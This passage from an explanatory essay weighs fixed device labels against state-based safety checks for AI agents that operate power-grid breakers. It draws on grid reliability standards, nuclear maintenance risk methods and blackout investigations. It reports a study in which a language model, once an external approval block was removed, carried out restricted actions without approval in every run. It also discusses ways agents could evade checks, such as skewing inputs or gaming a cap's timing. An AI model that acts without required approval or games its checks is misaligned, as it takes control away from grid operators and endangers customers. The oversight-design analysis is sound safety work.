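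A write that passes can still leave the network vulnerable, so the model next tests what would happen if another element failed. Control rooms already have software for this test, which is called contingency analysis. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, transmission operators and reliability coordinators must assess the grid's reliability in real time every 30 minutes, and they use this analysis as part of that assessment. To check an agent's write, they could run the same analysis on the copy of the network that already includes the write.

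Where an outage would cause an overload, the model also has to simulate the relays. The simulator that Rezaei and his colleagues used, for example, disconnects lines that exceed 110 per cent of their normal limit, and the larger the overload, the sooner it disconnects them. A line at 150 per cent trips after five seconds. If the network splits into islands, the simulator adjusts generators and disconnects customers until supply matches demand in each one. It then recalculates the flows and continues until nothing else trips.

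In the four-line city, opening two lines at peak loads the other two to 137.5 per cent of their ratings. The simulator would disconnect them after somewhat more than five seconds and report a loss of 3,300 MW. It doesn't model voltage collapse, unstable generators or faulty relays, so it would miss failures that depend on them.

Finally, the operator compares the result with what would happen without the write. The effect of adding write a to those already in force is C(S with a, x) − C(S, x). Without this comparison, the check could block a useful emergency action because it looks harmful by itself. Disconnecting 500 MW of customers, for example, is a good decision if the alternative is losing the whole city.

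The comparison should also include the risk of another failure. Suppose each of the four lines fails once a year and takes an hour to repair, close to the rates Rezaei and his co-authors used. With all four lines in service at peak, at least two have to be out at once before the city loses power. There are six possible pairs, so the expected loss at any moment is about 6 × (1/8,760)² × 3,300, or 0.00026 MW. After the agent opens one line, the failure of any of the other three could cause a blackout. The expected loss becomes 3 × (1/8,760) × 3,300, or about 1.1 MW, more than 4,000 times as high.

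These figures treat failures as independent, although storms and heat waves can cause several at once. They still show why a model should account for more than the immediate result. A model that counts only the demand lost straight away would rate the first opening as harmless at peak, just as it would at night.

### What the calculations cost

A network with 10,000 lines has almost 50 million pairs of lines and about 167 billion groups of three. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has reported solving one million double outages for the western North American grid in half a minute, using 10,240 processor cores. At that rate, 50 million pairs would take 25 minutes, during which demand could change considerably.

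Researchers have found ways to avoid most of this work without missing dangerous pairs. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich calculate the most that each pair could contribute to an overload, and discard the pair if even that amount is safe. They then use the remaining pairs to tighten their estimates, and repeat. Two rounds reduced the 5.3 million pairs in the Polish model to 6,128, which still included all 524 that caused overloads.

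Thacker's method finds the worst pair for every line and voltage limit that some pair would violate. It calculates an upper bound on the harm from each pair and tests the pairs with the highest bounds first. The search stops when no untested pair could be worse than the worst one already found. On public test networks with up to 2,869 junctions, the method found the same worst cases as testing every pair, with 130 to 3,800 times fewer evaluations for line flows and 170 to 23,700 times fewer for voltages. It is guaranteed to find the worst pairs only in linear models, which approximate the real behaviour of the grid. The results also go out of date once a corrective action changes the network.

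Checking one write takes much less computation than checking every pair. With the write already applied, the model only has to test each possible next failure, so a network of 10,000 lines needs about 10,000 tests. Each full cascade simulation of the Polish grid took Rezaei and his co-authors 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, testing one write followed by each possible next failure on that grid would take 14 to 24 minutes, or less than 15 seconds on a hundred such laptops. Testing all 4.2 million pairs would take one laptop between two and three and a half weeks.

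This weakens the argument that fixed labels take less work. To make a label cover the worst case, engineers must examine every combination of writes in every operating state, while a consequence model only has to evaluate the network's current state. A company can avoid this work by basing labels on a published threshold, as CIP-002 does, but then it hasn't checked whether they cover the worst case.

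Language models are not yet a good substitute for conventional software in this search. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the 20 worst double outages among 1,035 pairs in a small test network. The agents could run an exact calculation for only 80 pairs. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, found 30 per cent of the worst 20 on average, although its results varied widely between operating states. A simple rule found 52 per cent by ranking pairs according to how heavily loaded their lines were, and random selection found 8 per cent.

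Another rule in the experiment ranked pairs by how many lines met at their ends, and it found none of the worst 20. That count is a fixed property of the network, much like the number of links and lines that CIP-002 uses to rate a substation, whereas line loading depends on the operating state. The result is what critics of fixed labels would expect, though it comes from one small network and doesn't test CIP-002 itself.

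### Starting from the loss and working back

An operator can use simulation to predict what a proposed write would do, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable. Two established methods begin with that decision.

Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for companies that run critical infrastructure. Like CIP-002, it assumes an attack will succeed and focuses on the harm that could follow.

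*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes how a company chooses the events it most needs to prevent. Engineers and security specialists first agree on a threshold, such as a transmission outage that would cost more than $1 million to repair. They list events that could exceed it, including those that human error or natural disasters might cause, and remove any that could not also happen through computer systems. They then score each remaining event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage, the danger to people and the cost. In later phases, the company traces the systems that could produce the worst events and looks for engineering changes that would make the physical damage impossible.

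For the four-line city, a team might start with the outcome "the city loses more than 1,000 MW" and work back to its possible causes, which would include any two breaker openings at peak and a single opening during a repair. A list of individually important breakers would not reveal either. However, the method produces a ranked list of events at the time of the study, and a company that used it only to label the devices involved would lose the information about combinations and operating states.

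System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for AI agents, focuses more directly on commands. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the standard account of the method. As described in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe control actions and work out how those actions could occur.

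The handbook's advice on the first step rules out starting with devices. Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, quotes the handbook's instruction that losses "should not reference individual components or specific causes". Eclipse also quotes its definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings.

Analysts also consider the operating state when they identify unsafe control actions. In a later edition of his slides, Thomas (2024) describes a computer that disabled a spacecraft's thrusters in the air because it had wrongly determined that the craft had landed. The same command to the same thrusters would have been correct on the ground. The software worked as designed, so a search for broken components would have found nothing.

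An analyst could describe the danger in the four-line city in the same form, as an agent opening a line when demand is greater than the remaining lines can carry. Opening a line is immediately unsafe when demand is above 3,600 MW with four lines in service, or above 2,400 MW with three. STPA helps the analyst recognise that such a limit is necessary, but finding the number requires a power-flow calculation.

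### Simulators as gatekeepers for AI agents

Several recent prototypes test an agent's plan on a model of the system before carrying it out. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent plans actions to correct a problem on the grid, another runs them on an isolated copy of the network, and a third checks that they solve the problem without creating new ones. *From Detection to Action* applies a similar process to industrial plants and simulates the timing of each action as well as the final result. If the agents can't find a safe plan in time, the plant's safety system takes control.

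The agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* checks for overloaded lines, and for voltages more than 5 per cent from normal, only after it has made a change. That is a reasonable way to search for a solution in a simulator, where it can try up to 50 rounds of changes. On a live grid, the first bad change could start a cascade before the agent had checked its effects.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid that uses live measurements. Separate software blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. The block held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models and added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. When the researchers removed it, the language model they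 tested carried out the restricted actions without approval in all 45 runs that called for them.

These results show that software outside a language model can enforce a rule reliably. But this system's rule depends on the kind of action. An operator must approve every action with side effects, whether its predicted effect on the grid is large or small.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) describes software that judges each proposed command by its predicted effect. It tries the command on a model of the current network and releases it only if the network stays connected, lines and generators stay within their limits, and the amount of disconnected demand stays below a set maximum. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits that would be broken, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

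Rafy tested this on a standard network with 14 junctions and 20 lines and transformers. In 500 trials, a random generator that he had set to favour unsafe commands proposed 421 unsafe ones. A check of the commands' format alone released all 421. TwinGridShield released none of them, didn't block any safe commands, and took less than half a millisecond in 95 per cent of cases.

The perfect score shows only that the software followed its own rules, because Rafy used the same model to decide which commands were unsafe. His more useful test introduced errors. When demand at each junction could differ from the measured value by up to 20 per cent, the check accepted 5.63 per cent of the unsafe commands. When the true ratings of the lines were lower than the model assumed, it did much worse:

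| True line ratings compared with the model | Share of unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0% |
| 5% lower | 10.24% |
| 10% lower | 16.85% |
| 20% lower | 30.09% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out across a network, but lower ratings reduce the margin on every line. In the four-line city, opening one line at peak leaves 1,100 MW on each of the others. If hot, still air had reduced their true ratings by 10 per cent, to 1,080 MW, the opening would pass the check but cause a blackout.

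An operator can protect against this by leaving a margin. If the check used ratings 20 per cent below normal, it would block the first opening at peak. It would still allow three openings at night, when the last line would carry only 600 MW. As Rafy points out, larger margins will also block some safe commands. An operator would have to decide how many of these unnecessary blocks to accept.

Rafy's check also considers only one command at a time and doesn't test what would happen if another line failed. It would allow the first opening at peak even though that leaves the city one failure from a blackout. Two agents could cause the blackout without any failure. If they asked to open different lines at the same moment, and the software checked each request against the same picture of the network, both would pass. To prevent this, the software would have to handle requests in sequence and count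 every approved write as part of S, including those the agents had not yet carried out.

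## The case for keeping labels and adding limits that follow the state of the network

An operator can combine fixed labels with a consequence model. A device's label sets the minimum care that a write to it needs. A second test, based on current conditions, can raise that minimum but never lower it, so if the label requires a person's approval, a favourable test result doesn't remove that requirement. If a breaker's label lets an agent open it alone, but the test shows that opening it now would leave the network insecure, a person has to approve the write.

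Because the stricter of the label and the test always applies, a dangerous write goes ahead only if both allow it. An agent that distorted the test's inputs would gain no more freedom than the label already gave it. The drawback is that the false alarms from both remain. An operator who wants agents to work freely at night still has to give most devices low labels, and then depends on the test to catch dangerous writes at peak.

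FERC's Order 918 also keeps existing labels and adds controls, but it deals with computer security. Grid operators and nuclear plants are closer precedents because both combine fixed ratings with limits that depend on what is out of service.

### Operating limits on the grid

A system operating limit is a value that a flow or voltage must not pass if the grid is to stay reliable. Some limits come directly from equipment ratings, and others from studies of when the grid would become unstable. NERC's standard *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in force since April 2024, requires each reliability coordinator to write the method for setting limits in its area. For stability limits, the method must account for power transfers, demand, which generators are running and which equipment is out of service.

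Engineers can find a limit by modeling the expected operating state, raising the power transfer in the model until the grid is no longer N-1 secure, and setting the limit below that point.

The most serious limits are the interconnection reliability operating limits, or IROLs, which CIP-002 also uses in some of its ratings. NERC's *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), a voluntary guideline, explains that each one consists of a set of equipment to monitor and a value for that set. In the four-line city, the set would be the four lines and the value would be their total flow. The city is N-1 secure only if the lines left after one more failure could carry all its demand, so

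limit = (lines in service − 1) × 1,200 MW

The limit is 3,600 MW with four lines in service, 2,400 MW with three and 1,200 MW with two. If an agent opens one of the four lines at peak, the total flow stays at 3,300 MW but the limit drops to 2,400 MW. At night, when the city draws 600 MW, the agent could open two lines and stay within the 1,200 MW limit. A limit on the group's total flow therefore distinguishes safe openings from unsafe ones, which individual labels on four identical breakers could not do.

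Engineers calculate such limits at stages from ten years ahead to the last hour. NERC advises them to use more cautious assumptions the further ahead they work, because they know less about demand and outages. Engineers update the limits the day before, and some control rooms have software that recalculates them in near real time. Coordinators rarely create a new limit that late. If the grid reaches a state that nobody has studied, NERC advises operators to return it to a studied, secure state first and then decide whether it needs a new limit.

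*Reliability Coordinator Actions to Operate Within IROLs* (2017), another NERC standard, requires coordinators to have a plan ready for every IROL they identify a day or more ahead. If the grid exceeds an IROL, the coordinator must bring it back within the limit in a set time of at most 30 minutes. The plan can include load shedding, even though no customer has yet lost power. In the four-line city at peak with one line open, operators would have to close the line again or disconnect 900 MW of customers. If two coordinators have different limits for the same equipment, they must use the stricter one.

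Ordinary system operating limits are less demanding. Operators need a plan for a breach, but they don't always have a fixed deadline or a duty to disconnect customers in advance. Yet according to NERC, FERC has pointed out that breaches of ordinary limits started both the 2003 blackout and another in 2011. Sorting limits into serious and ordinary ones can therefore fail in the same way as labeling devices by criticality.

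### Importance measures at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants estimate their risk with a model that combines the probabilities of many equipment failures. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would seriously damage the reactor's fuel. Engineers also use the model to rank components by importance, commonly with two measures.

A component's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of total risk from accident sequences in which the component fails. It equals (R − R₀) / R, where R is the current risk and R₀ is the risk if the component never failed. A component's risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise if the component were out of service. It equals R₁ / R, where R₁ is the risk with the component out of service.

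Suppose an event that requires emergency cooling happens once every 100 years, and either of two pumps can provide the cooling. Each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the other. The failure of both pumps therefore contributes 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.00000001, per year to the core damage frequency. All other causes contribute 0.00001 per year.

| Pumps out of service | Core damage frequency per year | Compared with both pumps available |
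|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001001 | 1 |
| One | 0.00002 | About 2 times |
| Both | 0.01001 | 1,000 times |

Each pump has a Fussell-Vesely importance of only 0.1 per cent and a risk achievement worth of about 2, so both could rank well down the plant's list. With both pumps out, the risk rises a thousandfold. Adding the two separate increases underestimates this, predicting that the risk would only triple. Adding the Fussell-Vesely figures overstates the pumps' combined share of the risk as 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, because it counts the same accident sequence twice.

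### Assessing the plant as it is today

A criticality ranking doesn't show maintenance staff whether a pump's backup is already out of service. In the 1990s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that plants had taken many combinations of equipment out of service for preventive maintenance without assessing the effect on safety. The NRC (1997) reported that some of these combinations had raised the risk significantly. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1998) proposed requiring plants to assess the cumulative effect of everything out of service before they began work.

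The requirement is now in paragraph (a)(4) of the federal Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65. Before any maintenance, a plant must assess and manage the increase in risk that could result. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations that would make more use of risk-informed methods (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The rule still leaves a role for labels, because a plant may limit the assessment to components that an earlier evaluation found significant to public safety. That limit is sound only if the evaluation covered combinations of components, since an evaluation of one component at a time could leave out both pumps.

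The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for inspectors, measures the added risk as

(current core damage frequency − frequency with no maintenance) × hours / 8,760

The result is the extra probability of core damage during the work. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial for EPRI, gives typical thresholds for both this cumulative measure and the risk at a given moment:

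| Colour | Risk at the moment, compared with baseline | Extra probability of core damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 2 times | Less than 1 in a million | Normal work controls |
| Yellow | 2 times | 1 in a million | Some extra precautions |
| Orange | 10 times | 5 in a million | More precautions |
| Red | 20 times | 10 in a million | Plants never enter this level voluntarily |

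The plant would take more than 36 days to accumulate an extra probability of 1 in a million with one pump out, and 53 minutes with both out. With both out, it would reach the red level in less than nine hours, or immediately by the first measure.

Weglian points out a flaw in thresholds based on a multiple of the baseline. Suppose the plant's owners halve the risk from all causes other than the pumps. The core damage frequency with one pump out falls from 0.00002 to 0.000015, but rises from twice the baseline to three times. The plant is safer but further above the yellow threshold. Most American nuclear companies are moving towards cumulative thresholds, which avoid this problem.

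Some plants may also use the cumulative measure to keep a component out of service beyond its standard limit. They must restore it before the extra probability reaches 10 in a million, and within 30 days at most. For the single pump, the calculation alone would allow about a year, but the 30-day limit prevents a plant from relying on the model for that long, in case the model is wrong.

The NRC can also penalise bad risk assessments, which defenders of fixed labels consider difficult to do. If a plant has underestimated the risk, inspectors calculate the correct figure and subtract the plant's. The finding becomes more serious as the difference passes 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, with some credit for precautions the plant took anyway. A grid regulator could do something similar for an agent's writes, but only if the operator recorded the network's state at each write.

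### Four rules for an agent on the four-line network

Both precedents depend on people who plan most of their changes in advance, so neither proves that a layered design would work for agents. They do suggest what its parts should be. Suppose the four line breakers have low labels and their relay settings have high ones. An operator could then set these rules:

- An agent may operate a breaker alone if the other rules allow it, but a person must approve any change to a relay setting.
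- Before each opening, software works out the new limit for the lines that would remain. If the city's demand would exceed it at any time while the line is due to be open, the software refers the decision to a person. It counts writes that it has approved but agents have not yet made.
- All agents together may take no more than 1,200 MW of rated line capacity out of service in any 60 minutes.
- If the latest estimate of the network's state is more than a minute old, agents may not open any line without a person's approval.

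At night, these rules would let an agent open one line, wait an hour and open another. The software would refer a third opening to a person, because the city would then depend on a single line. At peak, the software would refer even the first opening to a person.

The rules are useful together because they stop different mistakes:

| Mistake | Result if nothing stops it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
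| An agent opens one line at peak | One more failure would black out the city | The state check, since demand of 3,300 MW is above the new limit of 2,400 MW |
| An agent lowers one relay's threshold from 1,200 to 1,000 MW at night | Nothing happens until a line fails at peak; the altered relay then disconnects a second line and the city loses power | The high label on relay settings |
| Faulty data show demand of 600 MW at peak, and an agent opens two lines | The city loses power | The hourly cap, which blocks the second opening |
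| Measurements stop at night, and an agent uses them to open two lines the next afternoon, an hour apart | The city loses power | The rule on old data |
| Work on two lines opened at night overruns into the afternoon | The city loses power as demand rises | The state check, if the software repeats it while the lines are open |
| Faulty data show demand of 600 MW at peak while one line is out for repair, and an agent opens another | The city loses power | None of the four rules |

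The overrunning work shows why approval at the time of the write isn't enough. With two lines open, the city stops being N-1 secure when its demand passes 1,200 MW, and it loses power when demand passes 2,400 MW. Software that repeated the check every few minutes would warn operators at 1,200 MW, while they still had time to close a line. The NRC similarly treats it as a deficiency if a plant doesn't update its assessment when conditions change.

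The limits don't stop the last mistake because the data are recent but wrong, and a single opening is within the cap. The operator could make this mistake less likely by having the software use the higher of the measured demand and the usual demand for that hour. That would catch a reading of 600 MW on a weekday afternoon, but not a smaller error.

More layers add little protection if they all rely on the same data. The cap helps with faulty data only because it counts rated capacity, which doesn't depend on the measurements. If it counted the predicted change in flows instead, the false reading would make the effect of both openings look small, and the cap would allow them.

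The cap should also apply to any 60-minute period, not to each hour on the clock. Otherwise an agent could open one line at 5:59 and another at 6:01. Nuclear plants face a similar problem because they must decide when to reset their cumulative risk to zero. Weglian mentions weekly resets as one option, and another is to reset when the risk has fallen close to its baseline.

When the data is old, the rule above blocks only line openings, because forbidding all writes would be unsafe if the network was already short of capacity when the measurements stopped. Operators could also use limits that engineers calculated earlier for the worst expected conditions, as grid operators without real-time tools already do. In the four-line city, a limit based on peak demand would rule out every unapproved opening until the data returned.

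### Urgent actions, disputed thresholds and a spent allowance

More checks can delay an action that would have prevented a blackout. Delay mattered in Spain in April 2025, when operators had to manually connect reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The four rules apply only to agents, so they would not affect protection relays. Software checks can be fast, as Rafy's was, so most of the delay would come from waiting for a person.

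Nuclear regulators handle the same problem with an exception. The NRC states that an assessment should not "interfere with, or delay" timely action to restore equipment. If workers restore it before the assessment is done, the plant doesn't have to do one. A grid operator could likewise let an agent reconnect whatever it last disconnected, or take one of a few emergency actions that engineers had studied in advance. The list of exceptions would have to be specific, because an agent with a general exemption could describe almost any write as protective, and even reconnecting a line can do harm on a lightly loaded grid by raising a voltage that is already high.

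Critics can also object that the thresholds are matters of judgement. NERC acknowledged in 2018 that its standards gave no specific criteria for deciding which limits were IROLs, and that coordinators had developed different criteria. When drafters proposed that each coordinator define its own unacceptable loss of demand, FERC staff called this a "fill-in-the-blank" requirement. The current standard still leaves the criteria to each coordinator. A coordinator with a threshold of 1,000 MW of lost demand would treat the limit on the four-line city as an IROL with a deadline of 30 minutes or less, while one with a threshold of 5,000 MW might not. EPRI (2003) found that risk criteria and thresholds also varied among nuclear plants.

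This objection applies to fixed labels too. The 3,000-point line score in CIP-002 is also a judgement, and it doesn't change when hot weather strains the grid. The layered design adds more numbers to argue about, such as the size of the cap and the age at which data become too old. But people choose these numbers in advance and in writing, so others can compare them with past incidents and correct them. For the state check, much of the threshold comes from the N-1 rule, which grid operators already have to follow.

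The cap is the hardest of the four rules to design. An agent could use up the allowance on routine maintenance at night, and another agent would then have to wait up to an hour to open a line that was damaging equipment. If the cap counted all writes, a faulty agent could exhaust it by changing a harmless setpoint back and forth. Raising the cap would solve this, but a cap of 2,400 MW would let an agent with faulty data open two lines at peak and black out the city.

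The operator could instead count each write by its predicted effect, so harmless changes would use little of the allowance. Nuclear plants' cumulative measure works this way, since a low-risk outage uses up the margin slowly. But the cap would then depend on the same model as the state check and lose its value as a backup. It would be simpler to keep counting rated capacity, exclude restoring and emergency actions, and let a person approve further openings once the agents have used the allowance. The agents would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but mostly at night, when delaying maintenance does little harm.

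## Do the critical devices stay the same between peak and low load?

Fixed labels work best if the same few devices stay critical as demand changes.

Simulations of the North American grid suggest that the critical devices stay partly the same between peak and low load, but these simulations cover only overloaded lines. Criticality labels are harder to apply to voltage problems. Two recent blackouts in south-eastern Europe, one at midday and one before dawn, came from opposite voltage problems on the same kind of equipment.

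### One grid in 46 operating states

The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*. They modelled the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines, using 46 snapshots from between 2008 and 2013. Each snapshot gives the grid's layout, generation, demand and line capacities under one set of conditions, and together they cover several seasons and both peak and off-peak demand.

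Each simulation began by removing three randomly chosen lines, as might happen in a storm or after an operating mistake. In the large eastern grid, all three came from the same region. The model recalculated the flows and how each remaining line's temperature would change. When a line overheated, the model removed it and recalculated. If the grid split into parts with unequal supply and demand, the model adjusted the generators and disconnected customers. The simulation ended when no more lines overheated. The researchers checked the sizes of the simulated cascades against outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the American north-west.

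The study counted lines that failed themselves, nearly always from overload, separately from lines that went dead only because other lines had failed. Dead lines were 3.77 times as common as failed lines, but they resulted from the overloads and did not drive the cascade.

Only 10.8 per cent of the grid's connections ever overloaded in the simulations, counting parallel lines between the same two places as one connection. The most vulnerable fifth of those that overloaded, about 2 per cent of all connections, accounted for about 85 per cent of the overload failures.

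The share of lines vulnerable in any one snapshot was even smaller. The researchers called a line vulnerable if they could be 95 per cent confident that it overloaded in more than one simulation in 2,000.

| Part of the grid | Vulnerable lines in an average snapshot | Lines vulnerable in two or more snapshots, compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 48 of 7,637 | 2.9 times |
| Western grid | 81 of 20,397 | 5.9 times |
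| Eastern grid: Florida | 37 | 1.1 times |
| Eastern grid: upper Midwest | 32 | 3.4 times |
| Eastern grid: Northeast | 130 | 2.1 times |
| Eastern grid: Mid-Atlantic and Great Lakes | 76 | 4.5 times |
| Eastern grid: Southeast | 11 | 11.6 times |
| Eastern grid: southern Plains | 14 | 3.3 times |

Much in these results supports the use of labels. Almost nine in ten connections never overloaded, in any season or at any level of demand. The failures were concentrated in a small group, and the same lines recurred more often than chance would explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that grid companies use records of past overloads to decide which lines to upgrade, although they warn that extra capacity on those lines could make others vulnerable.

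A line's position in the network also helped to predict whether it was safe. Almost no lines on dead-end branches ever overloaded in the simulations, because power diverted from a failed line elsewhere can't flow through a dead end. These branches can be found by removing every junction with only one connection, then repeating this until no such junctions are left. Of the lines that remained, between 7 and 19 per cent were vulnerable, depending on how deep in the network's core they lay. An engineer could work out a line's position from a map, without knowing the demand.

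The argument against labels is that the vulnerable lines changed, and few were vulnerable in every snapshot. A worst-case label would have to cover every line that ever overloaded, and that list is more than ten times as long as the list for a typical moment. The comparison is rough because the longer list includes lines that overloaded only once. Still, an operator who used the longer list would be asking for approval mostly on lines that were in no danger at the time.

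The snapshots also have few lines in common. The overlap in Texas was several times what chance would produce, but two random sets of 48 lines from the 7,637 there would share only 0.3 lines on average. In Florida, the overlap was barely greater than chance.

### Lines that overload and lines that start a cascade

The 2 per cent of connections that caused most of the trouble in these simulations were those that overloaded after something else had failed. But an operator deciding whether an agent may open a breaker needs to know how losing that line would affect the others. That effect can be dangerous even if the line almost never overloads, and minor even if it overloads often.

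The study is less informative about which losses are dangerous, because the researchers chose the starting failures at random and did not rank them. They did find that large cascades, in which customers lost at least 300 MW, tended to begin with lines that were closer to each other and to a vulnerable line than those that started small cascades.

That finding makes location useful for identifying critical breakers, but it doesn't produce a fixed list of them. If different lines become vulnerable as demand changes, the breakers close to vulnerable lines change too. Yang and colleagues conclude that the same disturbance can do no damage in one operating state and cause a large cascade in another.

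The distinction also explains an apparent conflict with the experiment by Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, who ranked pairs of lines by the number of connections at their ends and found none of the worst 20 pairs. A map can identify many lines that are unlikely to overload, but finding the losses that would overload the others requires knowing how much power the lines are carrying.

### Lines that fail together

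A label on a single line also leaves out which other lines tend to fail with it. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, looked for groups of lines that tend to fail together in the Texas grid. They simulated 5,000 cascades in each of 24 snapshots of the grid, one at peak and one off-peak for each season of three years.

Suppose ten lines each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a cascade. The average number of failures among them is 0.1 whether they fail independently or all at once, but the risk of a large blackout is very different. If they fail independently, the variance of the number of failures is about 0.1, and all ten almost never fail in the same cascade. If they always fail together, the variance is about 1, and all ten fail in one cascade in a hundred. In the Texas simulations, the variance in cascade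 size was between 1.2 and 40 times what independent failures would have produced.

The researchers measure how strongly a group of m lines fails together, which they call co-susceptibility, as

(a − b) / (m − b)

where a is the average number of lines in the group that fail when at least one does, and b is what that average would be if the lines failed independently. The result is 0 for independent lines and 1 for lines that always fail together. For the ten lines above, b is about 1.05. If six failed on average whenever any did, the group would score (6 − 1.05) / (10 − 1.05), or 0.55.

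Yang and colleagues found 171 such groups across the 24 snapshots, each with at least three lines. Group sizes varied widely between snapshots, and fewer lines usually belonged to them off-peak than at peak. How often a line failed did not necessarily indicate which group it was in. An engineer who labelled each Texas line by its own chance of failing would therefore miss the groups, and one who listed the groups would have to revise the list each season.

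They then tried to predict the range of cascade sizes from each line's chance of failing and the correlations within each group. In 21 of the 24 snapshots, the predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the simulations. The three exceptions were all at high demand. The authors think that more complicated patterns, involving several lines at a time, matter more when the grid is under stress. A list of dangerous groups, added to improve the labels, would therefore be least reliable at high demand, when operators most need it.

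### Critical loading

Demand changes the size of cascades as well as their location. Across the 46 snapshots of the American grid, the average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

Such large differences are possible because failures multiply. Suppose each failed line causes λ further failures on average. The expected total, including the original failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

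as long as λ is less than 1. With λ at 0.5, one failure leads to a total of two. With λ at 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.95 it is twenty. Higher demand raises λ because each line has less room for power diverted from its neighbours. The same small increase in λ therefore does much more harm on a busy afternoon than at night.

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and several colleagues have studied this effect in simulated grids. They describe a critical loading, a level of demand above which the expected size of a blackout rises sharply.

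The four-line city is an extreme case, because losing one line does no harm below the 3,600 MW threshold and causes a complete blackout above it. Real grids have many lines with different margins, so the harm rises less abruptly with load, but the increase is still far from proportional. A label based on average conditions, like the line scores in CIP-002, can badly understate the harm above the threshold and overstate it below.

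All of these simulations of the American grid use DC power flow, which leaves out voltage. Voltage was the main problem in both blackouts described below.

### Midday in a heatwave

On 21 June 2024, temperatures passed 40 °C in many parts of south-eastern Europe. In Montenegro, air conditioning made up about a third of all demand. Hydropower output was low, as it often is in summer, so the region was importing heavily over long lines. In the hour before the blackout, Albania imported 550 MW, nearly half of what it used.

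ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), the final report of an expert investigation for the association of European grid operators, describes two short circuits caused by trees. At 12:09, a 400 kV line in Montenegro short-circuited because a tree had grown too close to it. The line was carrying only 30 per cent of its rated load. Its power shifted to other routes, including the 400 kV line between Albania and Greece, which reached its highest flow of the month. At 12:21, a tree caused a short circuit on that line too.

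Over the next 33 seconds, protection relays disconnected three 220 kV lines, each of which was over its operating limit by roughly 15 per cent or slightly more. The relays worked as their owners had set them, but the settings were close to the operating limit and gave operators only seconds to react. The investigators considered this part of the cascade avoidable.

The two kinds of critical line are easy to tell apart here. The first line to fail was lightly loaded, so it would not have appeared on a list of lines likely to overload. The 220 kV lines would have belonged on that list only after the 400 kV lines were out.

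The imports now had to come by fewer and longer routes, and the lines still in service consumed more and more reactive power. At one 400 kV substation in Albania, the voltage fell to 272 kV. Automatic devices then made the shortage worse. For about two minutes, many transformers adjusted in steps to keep customers' voltage steady. Each step restored some of the customers' demand, which drew more current through the high-voltage grid and lowered its voltage further. Air-conditioner motors also draw more current as voltage drops, until they stall. Generators reached the limit of the reactive power they could supply, or disconnected to prevent damage.

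The voltage collapsed at 12:24. All of Bosnia and Herzegovina, nearly all of Albania, southern Montenegro and most of Croatia's Dalmatian coast lost power, about 3,500 MW of demand in total. Operators restored supply by about 16:00.

Conditions that day were demanding but not extraordinary. Demand in Croatia was below its record, and imports into the area had sometimes been 20 per cent higher than in that hour. The region's grid operators usually have trouble with high voltage, and they had not seen low voltage even during earlier periods of heavy imports.

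### A line that operators open almost every night

A third 400 kV line, which runs 123 km between Tuzla and Višegrad in Bosnia and Herzegovina, was already out of service when the disturbance started. Operators had deliberately opened it at 23:36 the night before.

When the line is lightly loaded, it raises the voltage at the Višegrad hydropower plant. The plant's connection is old, and its protection disconnects the plant if the voltage reaches 430 kV. The Bosnian grid has no reactors or similar equipment to bring the voltage down, so its operators open the Tuzla line almost every night. On the night of 20 June, this lowered the voltage at Višegrad by 10 to 15 kV, and the plant stayed connected.

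The next morning, a 300 MW power station that helped to control voltage in the region broke down. Operators switched the Tuzla line back on at 11:06. The voltage at Višegrad rose so much that protection immediately disconnected the hydropower plant's line, and within two minutes the operators had switched the Tuzla line off again. After the first 400 kV line failed at 12:09, they tried once more to restore the Tuzla line. They were still trying at 12:21, when the line to Greece failed.

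The evidence suggests that the nightly opening did not cause the blackout. When ENTSO-E simulated the event with the Tuzla line in service, the flow on one of the overloaded 220 kV lines fell by only 25 MW, too little to save that line or prevent the collapse. The investigators judged that keeping the Tuzla line open had been right because it kept the hydropower plant stable.

### Before dawn in spring

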